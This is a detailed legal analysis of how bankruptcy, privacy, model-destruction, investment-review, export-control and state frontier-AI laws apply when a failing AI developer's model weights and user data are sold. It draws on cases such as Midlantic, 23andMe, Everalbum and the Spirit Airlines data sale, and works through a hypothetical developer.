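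An earlier order in the same case is closer to what could happen to a model. Ditech had sold the servers that held some of its data. The court let the company abandon the records on them once its access expired, without having to replace the servers. If a developer abandoned model weights this way, whoever owned the servers could end up with a usable copy, unless the order or a contract required them to erase it.

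Security risk can be a reason to abandon files. ABI's *BlockFi Inc., In re* (2025) summarises a decision in the bankruptcy of BlockFi, a cryptocurrency lender. The court let the company abandon a store of data to avoid storage costs and cybersecurity risks, although creditors objected. Abandoning model weights for the same reasons would protect the public only if the company also destroyed every copy. If it just stopped paying to protect them, the risk would grow.

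People who want a model can ask the court to force the trustee to abandon it, but they are unlikely to succeed easily. In February 2026 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware refused such a request from parties who wanted to collect debts allegedly owed to the estate. It found that the trustee had reasonably refused to let them profit personally from an estate asset after they had failed to cooperate with him. A court could also refuse founders or users who hope to get a model for free.

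The main safety limit on abandonment comes from a case about toxic waste, *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986). Quanta Resources processed waste oil at sites in New York and New Jersey, and some of the oil contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. Its trustee wanted to abandon the contaminated oil because cleaning it up would cost more than the property was worth. When the trustee abandoned the New York site, he also ended the guard service and shut down the fire protection.

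In an opinion by Justice Powell, the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property in violation of state rules reasonably designed to protect public health or safety. According to Best Best & Krieger's *A Bankruptcy Trustee's Power to Abandon Property of the Estate*, a judge must set conditions that adequately protect the public before allowing such an abandonment.

A court could apply this rule to weights only by analogy. The situations are similar in that a dangerous model left unguarded could also harm people unconnected to the bankruptcy. A judge who accepted the comparison could require the estate to erase the files or pay for secure storage before giving them up.

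The analogy has serious weaknesses. *Midlantic* protects existing health and safety laws, so an objector would first have to find a law that abandoning the weights would break. The Court also limited its exception to "imminent and identifiable harm", and later courts have generally confined it to serious health risks, according to ABI's *Abandonment of Contaminated Land*. Leaking barrels meet that standard, but the harm from a stolen model depends on who steals it and what they do next. *Midlantic* also concerns only property that a trustee abandons, so it would not stop a trustee from selling the same model to a careless buyer.

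### A worked example

Suppose a developer called Tern files for Chapter 11 in Delaware. It trained one model itself, Tern One, and has kept the weights secret. It also sells Tern Clinic, which it made by fine-tuning (training further) a closed model licensed from a larger firm, Alder. Tern rents computing power and is $3 million behind on the bills. Two years ago it gave another company, Brook, a non-exclusive licence to Tern One, along with a copy of the weights, for $1 million a year. Tern also owes $15 million to a lender with a valid claim on all of Tern's property.

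A buyer offers $20 million for everything and agrees to pay the overdue computing bills as well.

| Asset | What the law allows | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tern One | Tern can sell it, and the lender's claim moves to the proceeds | The weights and code, subject to Brook's licence |
| Tern Clinic | Tern needs Alder's consent to keep or transfer the licence | Tern's own code and training data, and the working model only if Alder agrees |
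| Computing contract | Tern can transfer it once someone pays the $3 million | Computing power on the existing terms |
| Brook's licence | Tern can transfer or reject the contract, but Brook can keep its rights | $1 million a year if the contract transfers, and a competitor with its own copy |

If Alder refuses consent, how much of Tern Clinic the buyer can still use depends on how Tern built it. Some fine-tuning methods leave the base model unchanged and store the additions in a small separate file. The buyer could use that file with its own licensed copy of Alder's model, if both Tern's licence and the buyer's allowed this. Other methods alter all the weights, so Tern's work and Alder's are mixed in the same numbers. Tern could subtract the original weights to isolate its changes, but the changes would be useless without Alder's model, and Alder might claim rights over them too.

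Tern might do better in Boston, where the First Circuit's actual test applies. It could reorganise there under new shareholders and keep using Alder's model, because Tern itself would still hold the licence. That would not help a buyer that wanted to move Tern Clinic into a different company.

Brook's position hardly changes. If Tern rejects the contract, Brook can keep running its copy as long as it pays, though it loses technical support. If Brook later goes bankrupt, it will probably need the consent of Tern One's new owner to transfer the licence. Its copy of the files will still exist, and someone will have to guard or erase it.

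A more careful bidder might offer $17 million and promise strong security. The lender would get its $15 million from either offer, so it has no reason to care who wins. The first offer would leave $5 million for the costs of the case and the other creditors, while the second would leave only $2 million. The other creditors would lose $3 million and would probably object. If the lender were owed $25 million instead, it would bear the whole $3 million difference.

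In this example, Alder is the only outsider that can veto the buyer, and only for Tern Clinic. Although Tern One is the secret model, the judge is the only person outside the estate who has to approve its new owner.

### Britain, Germany and China

A British administrator can usually sell an insolvent company's assets without court approval. In a "pre-pack", the sale is negotiated in advance and completed almost as soon as the administrator takes office. The speed preserves value in a business that is losing staff, but regulators and users get no hearing like the one in which American states could challenge the Character.AI sale. A liquidator can disclaim burdensome property under section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986. Britain has no direct counterpart to section 365(n), so a licensee's protection depends more on its contract. Since 2020, suppliers of goods and services have generally been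 unable to end a contract just because the customer became insolvent.

In Germany, section 103 of the Insolvency Code lets the administrator choose whether to perform a contract that neither side has completed. Proposals to protect licensees as American law does failed in 2007 and 2012, so a company that relies on a licence to a German developer's model runs a greater risk of losing it than it would under American law. The Federal Court of Justice reduced the risk in 2015 by holding that the administrator has no such choice once both parties have fully performed a licence agreement. A one-off payment for permanent rights is therefore safer than a continuing subscription. The administrator needs the creditors' approval for a major sale, which again favours price over public safety.

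China's Enterprise Bankruptcy Law of 2006 also lets the administrator choose whether to continue or end unfinished contracts. If the administrator doesn't notify the other party within two months after the court accepts the case, the contract ends. Article 112 requires an auction unless the creditors decide otherwise. It also requires the administrator to follow any state rules that restrict the transfer of particular property, which matters for weights. The legislature began considering a revision of the law in September 2025.

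## Personal data in a bankruptcy sale, and the models trained on it

A rule in the US Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of consumers' personal information to protect people who may have no other part in the case. It allows a judge to call in a privacy ombudsman, as happened with Character.AI. Congress wrote the rule with customer lists in mind, so it is unclear how far it covers a model a company trained on its customers' data.

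### Toysmart and section 363(b)(1)

Toysmart.com, an online toy shop mostly owned by Disney, closed in 2000. It had promised never to share customers' information with third parties, then tried to sell its customer list, which included children's names and birthdays. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued, then agreed to a settlement that let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the website, to a buyer in a related business that would keep the old promises. Many states objected that any sale would break the promise. In 2001 a Disney subsidiary ended the dispute by paying $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

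Congress wrote the FTC's position into section 363(b)(1), according to Baker Donelson. The rule dates from 2005. It applies if the company gave customers a policy against transferring their personal information to outsiders, and the policy was in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The company can then sell the information in only two situations:

- The sale is consistent with the policy.
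- The court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman and approves the sale after a hearing. The judge must consider the facts and conditions of the sale and find that nobody has shown it would violate other law.

The last requirement is met unless an objector shows that the sale would be unlawful. The judge doesn't have to find that the sale is lawful.

Section 332 requires the U.S. trustee to appoint the ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. It lets the ombudsman tell the judge what the privacy policy promises, what customers might gain or lose, and which alternatives would protect them better.

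The rule doesn't apply to a company that never promised to keep data private. An AI developer with a careless privacy policy could therefore sell its users' conversations with less scrutiny than one that made strict promises.

### The 23andMe auction

The fullest test of the rule so far is the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, which analyses customers' DNA from saliva samples. Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025), which describes the case in detail. The company had about 13 million customers, and more than 80% had agreed to take part in medical research. In 2023 hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million customers. The resulting legal claims were probably the company's biggest financial strain, and they made customers and former customers its main creditors.

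Seven bidders took part in a three-day auction in May 2025, which opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with a bid of $256 million. The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit created soon after the bankruptcy filing by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive. She and her affiliates funded it. TTAM then offered $305 million. The court allowed a final round of bidding in June, and TTAM won when Regeneron didn't raise its bid.

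TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data. It also promised not to share personal information with insurers, accepted limits on reselling the business, and offered customers two years of identity-theft monitoring. About 1.9 million people, roughly one customer in eight, had deleted their accounts by the time of the hearing.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Many later settled or stopped opposing it, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to object. Their laws require a DNA testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before it transfers or discloses genetic data to certain third parties. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that California's lawyer told the judge the deal had "always been a sale of DNA to a third party".

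### The ombudsman's advice

*The 23andMe Bankruptcy* (Guerrini and McGuire, 2025) reports that 23andMe wanted an "independent customer data representative" instead of an ombudsman, but gave up that idea in April. The ombudsman was Neil Richards, a law professor, whose task included examining the buyer's security program.

Richards counted everything the company had told customers about privacy as part of its privacy policy, including reassurances elsewhere on its website. He thought different versions might apply to different customers, depending on when they signed up. He could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with those promises, and he could not rule out that it would break state law. Some state laws allow transfers to a company's service providers without consent, but he was not convinced that the buyer would act only as a service provider (Loeb & Loeb, 2025).

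Richards primarily recommended that 23andMe get each customer's "separate and affirmative" consent before transferring any data. The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data* says he based this partly on messages from worried customers. If the judge thought that too strict, Richards suggested letting TTAM take the data but use each customer's only after that customer agreed. His weakest option was to notify customers of the sale and remind them that they could delete their data. He also wanted TTAM to promise never to use the data against customers' best interests.

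### What the judge decided

Judge Walsh approved the sale on 27 June 2025. His opinion contains four rulings that could affect an AI developer.

**State law still applies.** The judge rejected 23andMe and TTAM's argument that a privacy policy permitting a sale freed them from state privacy laws. He reasoned that Section 363(b)(1) adds a limit on what a bankrupt company may sell, and that satisfying it doesn't remove other limits. He noted that general laws restrict transfers of firearms, controlled substances and human organs, and that nothing in the Bankruptcy Code suggests a bankrupt seller may ignore them.

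Under this ruling's reasoning, a bankrupt developer would also normally have to obey a law restricting the transfer of certain models, unless the restriction clashed with a clear purpose of bankruptcy law. A Delaware judge does not have to follow a Missouri bankruptcy court, but Walsh relied partly on a 1997 decision of the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges.

The privacy policy that counts is the official document in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy. 23andMe had warned customers in its policy since 2007 that a sale of the business might include personal information, so the policy allowed the sale. The judge acknowledged that a company could rewrite its policy just before filing. It might then avoid the ombudsman requirement, but a judge could appoint one anyway, and other laws would still apply. Under this reading, a Character.AI chatbot's promise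 to keep a secret would probably not count as company policy.

**The deal's structure can avoid the need for consent.** 23andMe planned to move its assets into a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary's shares to TTAM. The judge held that a transfer within the same corporate group, made to keep the business running, didn't require consent under the five states' laws. Those laws also don't regulate who may own a testing company. The states replied that customers' DNA would end up with a new owner either way.

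**The judge would not add a consent requirement of his own.** Such a requirement might have led TTAM to abandon the purchase, because customers in California and Texas alone were worth about three years of growth. 23andMe could also have reorganised under a Chapter 11 plan that gave TTAM new shares, which would have required no consent because the data would have stayed with the company. The company estimated that the reorganisation would cost at least $20 million, and TTAM's extra privacy promises would not have applied.

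The judge also declined to require TTAM to act in customers' best interests, because no one was responsible for deciding what that meant or enforcing it. He wrote that there was "nothing a court can do to ensure that customer data will be protected" after closing. A judge asked to guarantee the security of model weights would face the same difficulty.

California tried to stop the sale while it appealed. Walsh refused on 7 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Judge Denies California Bid to Pause State Data Transfer* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reported that a district judge also refused three days later and doubted that California had standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to appeal. The Eighth Circuit then let the sale go ahead, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented 23andMe.

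The facts favoured approval because TTAM offered jobs to the whole staff, planned to run the same service, and expected nobody new to see the data. A buyer that wanted the DNA to train a model would have had a weaker case, since the judge said his exception would not cover moving data to an affiliate that markets drugs. The process also depends on someone objecting. Walsh knew of only one other bankruptcy sale of genetic data, Invitae's in 2024, and nobody in that case objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman.

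### Whether the rule covers a trained model

The Bankruptcy Code defines personally identifiable information as details such as a name, email address or card number that someone gives a company to get a product or service for personal, family or household use. The definition also covers other information linked to those details that would identify the person or allow someone to contact them. A stored chat attached to a user's email address probably qualifies.

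Model weights are harder to fit into that definition because they have no entry for each customer, and most of the numbers reflect many people's data at once. An objector would have a better argument if the model could be made to reproduce a user's name together with something that person had typed. Whether it can depends on the model and its training.

The privacy rule may therefore not cover the model, even when it protects the chats. Objectors would then have to rely on other laws, some of which regulators have used to make companies destroy models.

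### Model destruction orders in the United States

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data. An early example was its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that the FTC accused of misleading Facebook users about how it would use their information. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the firm had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, so the order shows that bankruptcy doesn't prevent the FTC from demanding deletion, although the firm had stopped operating and didn't contest the case.

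Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and also developed facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that it had deceived users about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company settled in January 2021 without admitting the allegations. The settlement did not let Everalbum keep algorithms built with misused data, which earlier FTC settlements had allowed, according to Weil.

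The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy, within 90 days, all models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information, such as facial images, from users of the Ever app. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. It could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but only while that requirement lasted.

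The words "in part" make the order broad. If a company had trained a model on a million photos and only a thousand came from Ever users, it would have to delete the whole model. The FTC didn't have to show that anyone could recover a photo from the model.

The FTC's order against Everalbum also applies to the company's "successors and assigns" for at least 20 years, and it requires the company to tell the FTC within 14 days of any bankruptcy filing. A buyer of the whole business would find it hard to escape those terms. A buyer of only a model might argue that it was not a successor, but the order required Everalbum to destroy the affected models rather than sell them.

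In the second case, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight. The government accused them of collecting children's information without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. Under a settlement that a court approved in March 2022, they had to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with personal information collected from children through the Kurbo program. It was the first time the FTC had used this remedy under the federal children's privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

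The states cited both the Everalbum and WW orders in the Character.AI case. The WW order, which concerned its Kurbo app, is the closer match because the Character.AI dispute also involves young children's data. But both companies agreed to destroy their models. A creditor with millions of dollars at stake would be more likely to contest the destruction of a model, and neither settlement shows how a court would rule on that challenge.

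Model destruction is one of the few remedies that can eliminate a model instead of determining who owns it next. Whether it applies depends on how the developer obtained its data, not on what the model can do, so a harmless model trained on unlawfully obtained data might have to be destroyed even though the remedy would not reach a highly dangerous model trained on lawful data.

### The European test

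European regulators instead start by asking whether the model still contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Ireland's authority had asked for it because national regulators had no common position.

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it passes two tests. The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries. Regulators must consider all the methods that the model's operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer that claims its model is anonymous must document why.

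If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the consequences for later use depend on what remains in it:

| Situation | How regulators should treat later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the original developer keeps using it | Case by case, since the original breach may make later use unlawful too |
| The model contains personal data, and another organisation uses it | They consider whether the new user properly checked that the model was developed lawfully |
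| The developer has made the model truly anonymous | The original breach should not affect later use of the model |

The second situation would cover most sales by a bankrupt developer. The buyer should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and should check more closely if its planned use is riskier. These checks are difficult when the seller offers no guarantees and has lost the engineers who trained the model. Records like those Character.AI says it kept would help, if they are complete.

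Regulators can impose a fine, restrict processing or order deletion of some or all of the data. In some cases they can order the developer to erase the model itself, according to Fox Rothschild (2024). They must consider whether erasure is proportionate and whether the model could be retrained. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the opinion, notes that removing one person's data from a trained model may be technically complex.

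If a model was anonymised after training, a buyer could therefore face different results in the United States and Europe. Wording like Everalbum's would still require the model's deletion, because the company developed it with the prohibited data, but the European opinion could allow the buyer to keep using it. The American approach does more to stop developers from profiting from unlawful data, while the European one depends more on whether the people in the data are still at risk.

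### What a regulator can order and what a bankruptcy court can do

Regulators and bankruptcy judges have different powers over a model, and objectors may need both.

| | Regulator | Bankruptcy court |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether a company broke the law | Whether the estate may sell its assets, and on what terms |
| What it can do to a model | Seek or order its destruction, depending on the law | Exclude it from the sale, add conditions or reject the sale |
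| Control after the sale | Can monitor compliance and bring new cases | Very little, because the assets have left the estate |

The automatic stay does not generally stop a government agency from enforcing consumer protection law, though it limits the collection of money. So the FTC could seek a model's destruction during a bankruptcy. It might not finish before the model is sold, because investigations often take years and a bankruptcy sale can take weeks.

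A bankruptcy judge can act faster than a regulator but has a narrower job. If the judge excluded a model from a sale, the estate would still hold the files and could try to sell them later, unless the judge approved their destruction or a regulator required it. To protect the public, the judge would have to keep the model out of the sale while the regulator decided whether it had to be destroyed.

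Approval of a sale doesn't make every later use of a model legal. Spencer Fane explains that a sale order can protect a buyer from claims over the old company's conduct, but not necessarily from claims over what the buyer does next. Its example is a model trained on copyrighted material without permission. A buyer that kept using a model trained on unlawfully collected personal data could face a similar problem.

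### Creditors' losses and unlawful gains

Creditors and buyers argue that exclusions destroy value without helping users much. In the 23andMe case, the official creditors' committee fully supported the sale, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*. Many of the creditors were victims of the company's data breach, and stricter privacy conditions could have reduced the payments they received.

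Users may also want their data to go to the buyer, as Character.AI argued. Under a strict consent rule, someone who missed an email asking for consent could lose years of conversations. If a judge excluded the models from the sale too, the buyer would have to replace them before it could reopen the service.

Critics reply that a sale should not turn unlawfully obtained data into a lawful asset. Jones argues that deleting children's chats would not remove the commercial benefit of training on them. He also wants European data protection authorities to examine any transfer covered by their law. If a court allows the sale anyway, creditors collect money that the company could not have raised without breaking the law. Other struggling developers would then have less reason to obey the law.

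The creditors' argument is strongest when the buyer will run the same service under the same rules, as TTAM promised to do. The argument is weaker for the model than for the accounts, because a buyer can often replace a model but can't recreate a user's chat history. A judge could let the service transfer and give the buyer a fixed period to replace any affected model. If bidders knew about this requirement in advance, they would offer less, but they would not face an unexpected cost after winning.

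That compromise would be hard to apply to a developer whose only important asset was a large private model. Retraining it might cost more than the company was worth, and the judge would then have to choose between preserving the creditors' main source of repayment and protecting the people whose data the developer had misused.

### Selling a failed company's records to train AI

Personal data can also become part of a model after a bankruptcy, when an AI developer buys the failed company's records. Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026 and put its internal data up for sale along with its engines, flight simulators and airport slots. Google won the data in August with a $10 million bid, and another AI company, Mercor, was the backup bidder at $7.5 million, according to *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* (Lowenthal and Black, 2026). The data included years of emails, calendar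 invitations, spreadsheets and presentations, as well as records of employees' behaviour and productivity.

Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that the data includes about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages. Even if the whole price was for these messages, Google was paying less than two cents for each. Google plans to train AI models on the records, which experts told Smalley would be useful for agents that do office work.

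The flight attendants' union challenged the sale, and 121 members of Congress criticised it. Google then agreed to exclude medical information, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also accepted a process for removing identifying details, with a review by an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union. Google promised not to try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and the judge approved the sale on 17 November.

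These conditions came more from bargaining than from section 363(b)(1), which protects information that people give a company as consumers. Most of the messages came from employees, but *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) reports that the sale also included booking and frequent-flyer information from passengers, who are consumers.

The objectors also had more time than in the Character.AI case. The judge approved the sale three months after Google's winning bid was announced, while Character.AI scheduled its sale hearing for the week after the auction. Delay is more expensive for a chatbot service, which loses money every day it runs, than for an archive, which costs little to store.

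Removing names may not be enough. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever such a dataset is copied, licensed or stolen, someone finds a way to connect the details. Spencer Fane warns that a company archive will also almost certainly contain confidential legal advice and may include trade secrets belonging to suppliers or customers. One objector in the Spirit case said the sale wrongly included the objector's own intellectual property.

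A failed AI developer's archive could also be more sensitive because its engineers' messages and code reviews might explain how they trained a model, which methods failed and how they got around safety problems. If a court had the model destroyed but let a rival buy the archive, the rival could use those records to build a similar model.

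## Security and AI safety rules that could reach a sale of weights

When Judge Walsh approved the 23andMe sale, he reasoned that a bankrupt seller still has to obey laws that restrict the transfer of particular things, such as firearms. Whether anyone could stop a failing developer from selling a dangerous model therefore depends on whether such a law covers weights. A law could block the sale, place duties on the buyer, or require someone to notify an authority.

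US national security laws apply mainly when the buyer is foreign, and AI safety laws apply mainly to whoever trained the model. An American buyer that has not trained any models can fall outside both.

### Foreign buyers and US investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It also reviews some smaller investments in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data. The committee can set conditions on a deal, and the president can prohibit it or order the buyer to sell what it bought. In 2018 Congress clarified that these powers cover deals arising from bankruptcy or default on a debt.

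Parties to most deals can choose whether to notify the committee. Its first review lasts up to 45 days and an investigation can take another 45, after which the president has 15 days to decide. A buyer that doesn't notify the committee can close sooner, but the committee can still open a case afterwards. A later case offers little protection for a model, because the buyer may already have copied the weights abroad.

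The committee's best-known bankruptcy case is A123 Systems, a Massachusetts maker of lithium-ion batteries that had won a $249 million federal grant. A123 filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware in October 2012. The American company Johnson Controls had offered $125 million for its car-battery business. In December the American arm of Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, won the auction with a bid of about $257 million for most of the company. A123 sold its defence business separately to Navitas Systems of Illinois for $2.25 million.

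Some members of Congress and retired military officers objected that China would gain technology American taxpayers had helped fund. The judge approved the sale on 11 December, but it could not close until CFIUS cleared it in late January 2013.

A developer could copy A123's approach and keep its most sensitive model out of a sale to a foreign bidder. That would be harder if the developer had only one valuable model, because the weights used to answer customers' questions might also help someone attack a computer network.

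The wait would also be expensive. A123's deal needed about seven more weeks after the judge approved it. A developer losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as Character.AI reportedly did, would lose roughly $14 million in that time, more than half the cash that Smirks and Pangs bid. This gives a seller a reason to accept a somewhat lower offer from an American bidder. The prospect of a review can therefore keep weights away from foreign buyers even if the president never blocks a deal.

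The committee's powers mostly cover purchases of businesses, so a foreign company that buys only a set of files, or takes a non-exclusive licence, may fall outside them. The committee also generally cannot review a foreign investment in an American fund that buys the model if the investor gets no control and no access to technical secrets. It cannot review a purchase by an American buyer with American owners, however poor the buyer's security.

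### The withdrawn export control on closed weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have required a licence to export the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule excluded closed models less powerful than the best open model. It also made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies.

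Under that rule, a failing developer would have needed the government's permission to send a leading model to a buyer in most countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The withdrawal probably weakened investment review too. Foreign buyers have to notify CFIUS of many deals involving technology that needs an export licence. If closed weights had stayed on the control list, more purchases of AI developers would have required notice.

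The export controls that remained after May 2025 depend on who receives the technology and what they will do with it. An American seller needs a licence to send almost any unpublished technology to a company on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. The seller also needs a licence to send it to embargoed countries such as North Korea, and for some military uses. The Commerce Department can also tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, as it told the chipmaker Nvidia in April 2025. Such a letter could reach a developer before its auction ended if officials knew about the sale.

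Published technology falls outside these controls. A developer that couldn't sell its weights to a foreign company could still post them online, where the same company could download them. A sale between two American companies that keep the files in the country is not an export.

### Britain's power to call in a sale

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 reaches further because it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and to assets as well as companies. A minister can "call in" the purchase of information or techniques that have economic value, a category that almost certainly includes weights. The minister can then block the deal or set conditions on it.

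The Act also covers licences. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, because the technology had possible military uses. A licensing-and-hiring deal could therefore be reviewed even if the developer stayed independent.

Buyers have to notify the government in advance only when they acquire a large enough stake in a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors. AI is one of those sectors, but the regulations cover only AI used to identify or track people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A developer of general chatbots might therefore not be covered. Someone who buys only the weights never has to notify the government, though a minister can generally call in the purchase for review up to five years later.

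An administrator who takes control of a failed company doesn't have to notify anyone, because the Act disregards the rights that administrators hold during the insolvency. In July 2025 the government proposed to exempt the appointment of liquidators and official receivers as well. These exemptions let an insolvency officer take charge quickly, but they don't cover anyone who later buys from the officer.

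Speed is the bigger problem, because a first review can take 30 working days, while an administrator can complete a pre-arranged sale on the day they take office. If the purchase required notice and the buyer gave none, the sale is legally void, but the buyer would still have the files. This regime gives an official the clearest power of any in force to stop a careless domestic buyer, but nobody has to tell the official about a sale of weights alone.

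### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but it doesn't cover giving people abroad access through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

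If a Chinese developer failed now, anyone moving its secret weights abroad, including a bankruptcy administrator, might have to register the export, and under the final rules might need a licence. A foreign buyer might avoid these controls by leaving the weights on Chinese servers and selling access abroad, though China separately reviews foreign purchases of important technology companies. The draft rules wouldn't affect a sale between two Chinese companies that keep the model in China, because that isn't an export.

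### Whether a buyer counts as a developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that could apply to American buyers of weights. All three cover "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Each law also covers developers based outside the state if people in the state can use their models.

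California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Taking over a finished model does not by itself make a buyer a frontier developer under this definition.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in 2025, covered transfers of frontier models. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, anyone who received full rights to a frontier model became its "large developer" if the seller kept none of those rights. The buyer then took on all the developer's duties, even if it was a new company with no revenue.

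Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), a buyer that receives every right to a model no longer becomes its developer. Governor Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 wording and adopted a definition of developer almost identical to California's. The Act takes effect in this form on 1 January 2027.

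Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also defines a developer as someone who trains a frontier model or initiates its training. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Whether a developer's duties follow the model therefore depends largely on the form of the sale. Someone who buys the developer's shares acquires the legal entity that trained the model, and its duties continue. In a section 363 sale, the buyer usually acquires the assets but not the company. The old company still fits the definition of a developer even though it no longer has the model, and the new owner may not fit it.

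A buyer that trains the model further might be covered by these laws again. All three states count both the original training and later fine-tuning when they measure the computing power used to train a model, so a frontier model remains one after slight changes. But California and New York also require that the person "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and a buyer could argue that it used only the small amount its own changes needed. Illinois leaves out those words, which gives its attorney general a somewhat better case.

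The strictest duties also depend on revenue. All three laws reserve them for "large" developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Character.AI's $5.3 million a month comes to about $64 million a year, far below that threshold. A developer that earned $600 million in 2026 and $300 million in 2027, the year it failed, would count as large throughout 2027 but not from 1 January 2028, even if its models were still unsold.

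California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and may recommend changes. It could recommend covering whoever owns a frontier model, but only the legislature can change the statute.

### Notice when a model changes hands

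The New York and Illinois laws mention transfers in one place, their rules on disclosure statements. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and in both states "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

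For a privately held developer, the statement has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did in the previous five years. A similar rule for buyers could have forced Smirks and Pangs to name its backer, which it at first kept secret.

However, it is unclear who has to renew the statement after a sale. The duty falls on a large developer, so a buyer that trained nothing could argue it has no statement to file, while the seller no longer operates the model. The penalty clauses are broader and refer to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a required disclosure. An attorney general could cite those words against a buyer, but the buyer would answer that the section never required it to file.

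Even if the clause binds the buyer, it has little force. Neither state requires notice before the sale or an explanation of how the buyer will protect the weights, and neither lets an official reject the buyer. The penalty is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) and the Illinois Act, so a full year of noncompliance would cost $365,000.

The definition of "deploy" in the three laws might produce earlier notice. They define it as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying", among other purposes, which seems to cover handing over weights in a sale. If so, a developer selling a new model that the public had never had access to would have to publish a report on it by the time of the sale. A large developer's report would also have to summarise its tests for catastrophic risks. If the developer had already offered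 the same model to customers, the sale would require no new report.

### Security when the staff have left

All three laws require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, although the Illinois requirement doesn't start until January 2028. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". This provision covers theft and leaks while the developer still has the files. It wouldn't restrict a sale that a judge approves, because that sale is authorised.

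These duties belong to the company, so they don't end when the security team resigns. Federal law (28 U.S.C. § 959(b)) also requires a trustee or debtor in possession to manage property according to state law, though courts disagree about how far this applies to a trustee who is only liquidating. But none of the three laws requires a developer to set aside money for guarding its models, keep a minimum number of staff, or name someone to take over. A framework that relies on a team of engineers may be impossible to follow once they have left.

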